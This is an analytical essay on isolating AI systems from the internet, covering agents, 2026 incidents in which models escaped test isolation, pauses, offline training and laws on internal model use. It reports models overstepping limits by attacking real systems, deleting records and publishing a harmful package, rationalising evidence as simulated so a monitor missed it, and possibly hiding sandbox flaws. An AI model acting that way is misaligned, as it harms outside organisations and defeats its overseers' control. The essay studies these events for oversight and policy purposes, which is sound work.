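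In October 2024 Anthropic let customers direct Claude to operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. It argued for starting while models were still fairly weak, so that it could learn about safety problems before the stakes became too high. Claude completed 14.9 percent of the tasks on a standard test on which people usually complete more than 70 percent. For safety reasons, Anthropic had not given the model internet access while training it to use a computer. It advised customers to limit the websites Claude could visit and to have a person confirm important actions.

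OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that used a web browser to do things like order groceries. OpenAI reasoned that a model could do many more everyday tasks if it could use the same buttons and menus as people. Operator asked the user to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email, handed over control when a site required a password, and refused some tasks, such as bank transfers.

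Starting with weak models is a sensible way to learn, as long as the developer is willing to disconnect them if it learns something alarming. But between WebGPT and Operator, much of the responsibility for safety moved from the software to the user. WebGPT couldn't submit forms, whereas Operator could submit many if the user agreed. An isolated system's gatekeeper also has to approve things, but somebody ordering groceries does it every week and has no particular reason to be suspicious, so automation bias seems very likely.

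### Why developers want to connect their models

Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted in their survey that oracles would not remain oracles for long. Their main example is finance, where trading programs make decisions in fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose money to one that didn't. They expected traders to adopt most advances in AI quickly, with little chance for anyone to vet the decisions.

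They also describe American military plans to have people supervise armed robots and step in if something goes wrong, instead of ordering each attack. Some missile defences already gave the operator only a few seconds to override the computer. In both cases the person is the slowest part of the system, and a competitor or an enemy can exploit the delay.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that isolation also makes a system worse at answering questions. A system that can act can choose what to read, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem, while an isolated one has to work with whatever people give it. If Gwern is right, a developer that cares only about good answers still has a reason to connect its system. WebGPT is a modest example. In 56 percent of comparisons, evaluators preferred its answers to ones that people had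 written using the same browser.

Much of the commercial advantage of connecting a system is convenience. Suppose that booking a business trip takes 60 steps on websites. An isolated system could print instructions, but following them at 30 seconds a step would take the traveller half an hour. With a connected system, the traveller might need only a minute to approve the final price. A company whose staff take 10,000 trips a year would save more than 4,800 hours. These numbers are invented, but they fit the complaint of the defence official who worked much faster with Claude at home. The company gets all of the time saved, but strangers may suffer some of the harm if the system misbehaves, so the company has less reason to be careful than it should.

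Customers can also push developers to keep systems isolated, as the intelligence agencies that feared leaks did. But customers with no secrets to protect have much less reason to accept a slower product in case its developer trained it badly.

### Connections by mistake

In 2026 developers found that some models they believed to be offline could reach the internet. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests. It found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests the same day, it reported a week later. By September it had found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

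All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had to retrieve secret data from a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the partner's test environment was misconfigured and left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for its target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

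These failures were rare. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records and found six runs, roughly one in 23,500, that were involved in the three incidents it disclosed in July. A test of a few hundred runs would probably have shown nothing wrong. But developers run such tests many thousands of times, so they have to plan for failures that rare. The scan also missed some records of runs with internet access, including those of the fourth incident, which happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

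At first Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the internet was part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

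False statements in the instructions probably made this worse. A model that reaches a website after being told it has no internet access has some reason to think the website is fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore advises testers to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there isn't any, because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails.

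OpenAI had a similar problem with a testing partner, Irregular. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), Irregular meant to keep a test offline but accidentally connected it to the internet. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one.

Britain's AISI, by contrast, had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, which was its standard practice at the time but has since changed. In nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate isn't comparable with one in 23,500, because most of the runs behind the lower figure may never have reached the internet.

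A connection that people know about and monitor may be less dangerous than one they think they have closed. AISI knew that its models were online. OpenAI, whose models AISI was also testing, reported that AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. It's unclear how long the activity had been going on by then. By contrast, nobody noticed Anthropic's January incident until August.

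### Models that got out by themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got online during a training run, with the help of a badly configured server.

Yudkowsky and Soares had written that developers' limits on what AI-written code can do "are regularly broken". These incidents support that, but they also show human decisions that made escape easier. OpenAI staff had seen a model reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how serious this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

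OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards that protect its customers. It ran the models without the usual restrictions to measure what they could do, and its monitoring of models' reasoning didn't cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. It later found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

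The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so withholding it from the public had not protected Hugging Face. The system OpenAI was trying to isolate had fewer safeguards than an ordinary connected chatbot available to customers.

Anthropic similarly admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence in its tests, the way the environment was set up. This fits Sotala and Yampolskiy's worry that confinement would make teams complacent.

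Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic later tried a new monitor, an AI system that reads a model's reasoning, on the records of its incidents. The monitor caught all of them except the one involving Mythos 5, which it missed because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. A person reading the same reasoning might also have believed it. Anthropic did at first, though it had published its initial findings in a hurry.

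### The pauses

Both companies stopped some of their work after these incidents:

| When | Developer | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 23 July | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
| After the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Riskier training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
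| From 20 September | OpenAI | Its most advanced training | 11 days |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, often by running programs or using other tools, so it gives the model many chances to find a way out of its isolation. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Smaller training runs continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

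The new precautions also have a continuing cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers. OpenAI also reports that securing the places where models train has cost it a great deal and delayed its research.

Anthropic had begun to spend heavily on security before it discovered the incidents. From April, it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default. This is evidence that developers don't always put products first. But the effort had missed the tests, especially those run by outside partners, and the models got online during those tests.

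The pauses were too short to show that either company would give up a large commercial advantage for safety. Two weeks is a real delay in a fast-moving industry, but customers could keep using the existing models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work but "neither is stopping."

### The return to offline training and testing

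The changes in October went further than the pauses. On 9 October Anthropic reported some less serious behaviour by Claude in tests and internal use. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and had worked around a restriction to reach data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of these cases as minimal, but Anthropic still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

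In August, Anthropic made offline testing the default only for cybersecurity tests, in which a model is told to attack something. The October decision covered all internal evaluations. That seems right, since a model can submit the wrong form without being told to attack anything.

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had cut live web access from all training of its most advanced models. During training, the models now search and browse a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the decision reflects the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. This is close to the principle that Nakano and colleagues proposed at OpenAI in 2021. The company applied it to all frontier training only after its models had escaped twice in three months.

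The new arrangement is still not complete isolation, because training and tests need some outside connections so that they can run and people can monitor them. OpenAI tested its defences by having its strongest models try to get online and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. The models found flaws, including ways out of the small virtual machines that contain each task. OpenAI fixed these and sent corrections to the open-source projects whose software it used. It reported that the models found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

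Using models this way is sensible because they can try far more attacks than human testers could. It also makes OpenAI partly dependent on the honesty of the models it is trying to contain. A misaligned model could report most of the flaws it found and hide one. OpenAI can reduce this risk by using several different models and monitoring what each one tries, as it does in other work. But a report of no flaws is weaker evidence of safety if the tester might have a reason to hide them.

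A model can use a stored copy of the web to practise finding a museum's opening hours, but not to practise buying a ticket, because a stored page doesn't respond. For that, the developer has to build an imitation of the ticket office, and a model that has seen thousands of imitations might treat a real one as another exercise. Mythos 5 made something like that mistake, or at least used it as an excuse. Nobody has shown that offline training makes the problem worse, but developers would do well to test for it before they connect a model trained this way to the internet.

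### Whether the reversal refutes the prediction

Two of the leading developers have taken important parts of their work offline for safety reasons, at some disadvantage to themselves, so the claim "They won't" is now wrong if taken literally. They acted within two weeks of each other, so fear of falling behind didn't stop either one. Yudkowsky and Soares expected competition to make this kind of restraint very difficult.

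However, competition may not have been very strong here. A stored copy of the web provides much of what a model needs for training, so the companies could disconnect and keep most of the benefit. They had also just had embarrassing and potentially expensive accidents. OpenAI says its rule will last until better safeguards are in place, which leaves it free to reconnect. A better test will come if a competitor keeps training on the live web and its models are noticeably better.

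The prediction is much more accurate for released products. ChatGPT and Claude still search the live web for their customers, and agents still use websites and run programs. Anthropic has also opened a research preview of a standard that lets AI agents operate physical devices in laboratories and factories. Released models have safeguards that the models in the July tests lacked, and most customers don't ask them to break into anything, so they may well be safer online than a model in training. This is a reason to use monitoring and alignment, but it still means that developers don't rely on isolation once a model is in use.

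Developers are therefore isolating models mainly at stages when no customer is using them. This roughly fits the argument from usefulness, since isolation sacrifices little when nobody needs the system to do anything yet. Isolation is still worthwhile at these stages, because a model in training may not have finished its safety training and nobody knows exactly what it can do, so having it online then is particularly risky.

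A developer also loses control of a model if it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with enough computing power can then connect the model to whatever they like. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those behind the Hugging Face incident. Yudkowsky and Soares note that smaller organisations tend to connect new models to every available tool as soon as they can. Even if every leading laboratory kept its systems isolated, someone else could soon run a similar one without isolation.

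It would be clearer evidence against the prediction if a developer offered a finished, profitable model to ordinary customers only in isolated form because it didn't trust the model. None of the developers that deliberately connected their systems since 2021 did this. For models now in offline training, nearly everyone who reads the outputs works for the developer or one of its testing partners. These people can decide to use the outputs in the next model or in the company's own software, and the public may not learn of this until much later.

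## Who may use isolated systems, and who oversees the use

A developer that withholds a model from the public still has to decide who inside the company may use it, and for what. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models.

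Internal use has advantages over release. It keeps criminals away from the model, and a few thousand employees are easier to monitor than hundreds of millions of customers. A company can also switch off an internal model overnight without disrupting anyone else's work. Mills describes a compromise in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and customers get products for fields such as business, science and mathematics. For example, a hospital might get a program that reads scans, but not the general model behind it.

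Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, because a developer's responsibility begins in training and covers how it uses its own models. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, which supports this. Staff also give internal models some of the most consequential work, such as building the next model. Fewer people can notice an internal model's mistakes, because it is used by employees with deadlines and not by the millions of users who complain about a released model or the researchers who publish its faults.

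The two sides mostly worry about different dangers. Restricting a model to internal use protects well against misuse by strangers, but not against a misaligned model, and it makes abuse by the developer easier to conceal. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and an internal-only policy would leave those executives in charge of the model.

Some models are already used only inside the company that built them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which seemed to be more powerful than its best public one. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, so safety wasn't necessarily the reason for keeping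 Model 2 internal. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2's risks than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### Who can act on the answers, and who can see it

Release and internal use are not the only options, and each arrangement gives the outputs to different people:

| Arrangement | Who can act on the outputs | Who can see that they do |
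|---|---|---|
| Public release | Almost anyone | The developer, from its records, and to some extent outside researchers |
| Selected partners | The partners' staff | The partners, and the developer if the model runs on its servers |
| Government use on a classified network | Officials with a security clearance | Their superiors, and a few inspectors and legislators |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer |

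OpenAI planned to release its model Astra broadly but to limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic had earlier restricted a Claude model to a group that, as TheBlaze reported, included Cisco, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation.

These are sensible first users for a model that finds security flaws, because they can repair software that many other people depend on. A fix from the Linux Foundation protects people who have no access to the model. But JPMorgan Chase can also repair its own systems before a small bank knows there is anything to repair. The developer chooses who gets this head start, and the small bank has no obvious way to ask for it.

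A developer that supplies a model for a government's air-gapped network gives up most of its ability to see how officials use it, so it can't easily check whether they respect any limits in the contract. Refusing to supply the model may not help either, because another developer may supply one. After the Pentagon cut its use of Claude, OpenAI announced within hours that it would provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

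### The power of whoever asks the questions

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2012 about operators who want power. Such operators have the most to gain if nobody else can question the oracle. If only one company could question an oracle much better than any human adviser, that company's chief executive could ask which rivals are about to run out of money, how to word a bill so that legislators overlook a loophole, and which of the company's directors would support removing the others.

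Exclusive access can also help a developer extend its lead. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

If one developer kept all of this advantage to itself, it would make two years' progress while a rival made one, so its lead would grow by a year every year. METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so the lead could grow by between about five weeks and nearly two years each year. Anthropic's rivals also have capable models, so the real advantage is probably much smaller. It would be larger if one developer's internal models moved far ahead of everyone else's.

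Isolation gives some protection against such an operator, because the people he needs to carry out the system's advice can refuse or tell a journalist. Connected agents would do neither unless somebody had designed them to. The protection is weaker if the system is good at dividing a plan into harmless-looking pieces. For example, a programmer who writes one small part of a surveillance tool may not know what the other parts do.

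A developer could reduce this risk by requiring two people from different departments to approve certain questions, such as those about an election or the company's own board. The system would record each of these questions where neither person could delete it, and outside inspectors could read the record. Inspectors would learn more about an operator's intentions from the questions than from the answers, since even an accurate answer reveals little about why somebody wanted it.

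### What the law requires of unreleased models

No American or European law specifically requires a developer to record its staff's questions in this way. The laws on internal use mostly require developers to assess catastrophic risks and report their findings to an official.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

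The public can't read these summaries, because they are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A developer has to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or testing. A developer can therefore use a model in-house for years without publishing a report, but must publish one if it gives the model to even a single partner for the partner's own work.

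The law's definition of catastrophic risk also fits isolated systems poorly. It covers a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, but only if the model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
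- evades the control of its developer or user

Alice's bacterium would not clearly fit any of these, because it isn't a weapon, Alice approved it, and the system stayed isolated. The definition covers a scientist who asks an oracle for a virus to use as a weapon, but it may not cover most of the harm that honest people could do by following bad advice.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model escapes but hurts nobody, the escape usually counts as an incident only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A dangerous discovery doesn't count by itself. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, but the incident rules didn't clearly require it.

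The computing threshold may leave out some very capable models too. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's December disclosure that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training. A commenter replied that the largest Claude models may well have used more. If so, the law covers Anthropic's strongest models but not some that were at the frontier only months earlier. The state has a way to fix this, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

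The maximum penalty for even a clear violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company that has to send the summaries. The law's protection for whistleblowers may matter more. It forbids developers to punish staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel inside the company. But it covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A chemist who uses the model and notices that a colleague is asking it strange questions would have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections.

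New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that large developers will send their summaries of internal risks to a new office in the state's financial regulator. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost up to $3 million. The office can also require further reports by rule, so New York could demand information about internal use without passing another law.

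Both state laws could lose force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. It therefore provides little oversight of models on classified networks.

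The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, so the Act should cover many of the models that the state laws don't. Developers have had duties under these provisions since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply, but Meta refused to sign.

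The code asks developers to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to protect unreleased models from theft. But developers send the full report on a model to the EU's AI Office around the time they put the model on the market. It's disputed how far the Act covers a model that never reaches the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, suggests that it doesn't cover purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a public chatbot may well be essential to a product, but it's easier to argue that the Act excludes a model that only helps researchers explore ideas. Pistillo's paper on internal deployment sets out arguments on both sides.

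The US federal government relies on developers' cooperation. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, created a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", a term the order doesn't define. Agencies had until 1 August to define which models the process covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Latham & Watkins note that the test for coverage is classified, so a developer may have to ask the government whether its model qualifies.

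A model that never goes to partners never enters that 30-day window, so the order has the least effect on the models that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that can design biological viruses but can't break into computers. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, it expressly creates no mandatory licensing or advance approval.

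None of these rules requires a developer to get permission before its staff start using a new model. Engineers could start using a model in January to write its successor, and an official in Sacramento might not read a summary about it until March.

### Whether the reviewer can say no

Other rules apply when people use an AI system's outputs. These rules usually rely on a person to approve or reject each output. That person is a safeguard only if they have enough time to examine the output, enough knowledge to find any problems, and the authority to reject it.

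Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes close to requiring all of this. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or welfare benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their outputs, and override or stop them. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

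Neither article sets a minimum time for a review. Organisations must give overseers the "necessary support", which a court could interpret to include time. Until a court does so, a welfare office could give a trained official 300 cases a day, which leaves just over a minute and a half for each.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. The Act exempts military and national security uses. AI research isn't on its list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 gives no particular protection when an engineer at an AI company approves code that an internal model wrote for its successor.

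In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, a program must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the program. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify.

In guidance issued in 2022, the Food and Drug Administration treated software for urgent decisions as failing this test, because a doctor wouldn't have time to review the reasoning. The agency loosened other parts of its approach in January 2026, including for some programs that give only a single recommendation. Doctors clearly have the legal authority to reject a program's advice, but they don't always know enough to tell when they should. The dermatologists who read an AI system's sources before deciding could independently review the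 basis for its answers, and they still gave up many correct answers for wrong ones. The agency doesn't check exempt programs before doctors use them, so the doctor may be the only check.

Military rules are the vaguest. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't specify how many minutes they need or what they must check, which is understandable, since a sailor facing an incoming missile has less time than a planner choosing next week's targets. The directive is also about weapons, and a program such as Maven, which only recommends targets, isn't a weapon. The officers who approved the strike on Minab presumably had the authority to refuse, but they didn't have the analyst's note about the school, and the public doesn't know how much time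 they had.

Regulators could make adequate review time easier to enforce by limiting how many outputs each reviewer may approve per day. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and a reviewer has six hours a day for checks, the limit would be 18. An inspector could then establish that an office approving 100 outputs a day with one reviewer is breaking the rule, without having to judge individual cases.

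A reviewer's authority to refuse is harder to measure. A reviewer who never refuses anything might be working with an excellent system, or might have learned that refusals annoy managers. An inspector could check what happened after past refusals. If a manager reversed most of them or moved the reviewer to another job, the reviewer had no real authority.

### Proposals for independent oversight

A developer could run such inspections itself, but it would be judging its own staff, and METR's work at Anthropic shows why outside review helps. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*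 (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The reviewers could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that put the best estimate just below two and added that it seemed plausible the true figure was higher. The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it wasn't false, and people outside the company would not have known about the difference without METR.

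According to Lorica, METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state that Anthropic had done this and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers had to take METR's word for much of the rest.

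In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one concern is that AI might move from collaborating with people to leading them, for example by choosing the direction of research. That could also happen with an isolated system if researchers ran whatever experiments it suggested.

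This is a good plan, but a company that invites evaluators can stop inviting them unless the law requires outside evaluation. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of California's law would have required yearly third-party audits. The final law requires developers only to describe how they use third parties, not to hire any.

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic, but a company with billions in revenue could afford even a team twenty times as large. Finding qualified people is harder than paying them. The California draft delayed its audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could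 grow.

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is well placed to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests having existing federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first. These centres already have secure buildings and government contracts, and they don't rely on AI companies for money. But they depend on Pentagon funding, so they would be less independent when judging how the military uses a model. The Federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners, which would let the small bank apply to become one.

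Secrecy is a stronger objection. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers, and publishing a better training method could make the race faster. Publishing a new attack on encryption would be worse. But these risks justify limiting only what reviewers publish, not what they see. Each additional reviewer could also leak or steal something, so it makes sense to use a small number with security training. Governments create a different problem when they keep safety rules secret, because outsiders can't tell whether companies are following them. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

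The hardest objection to answer is that a developer that waits for a reviewer could fall behind one that doesn't. When OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August, an analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if it didn't pause internally as well. A country could solve this problem among its own developers by requiring all of them to wait, but they could still fall behind developers in other countries.

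OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers each adopt common limits and not cross one until they can better understand and monitor their models. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own figures. He pointed out that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Two models with the same loss could therefore give answers of very different power.

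Most of these proposals concern how capable a model is and how fast the next one is coming. For an isolated system, a reviewer would also need to know which of its answers people used. An evaluator inside a company could randomly pick 50 outputs that staff adopted in the past month, such as changes to training code or decisions about which experiment to run. For each one, the evaluator could ask who approved it, how long that person spent on it, and what would have happened if they had refused. This would take a few days and wouldn't require publishing trade secrets.
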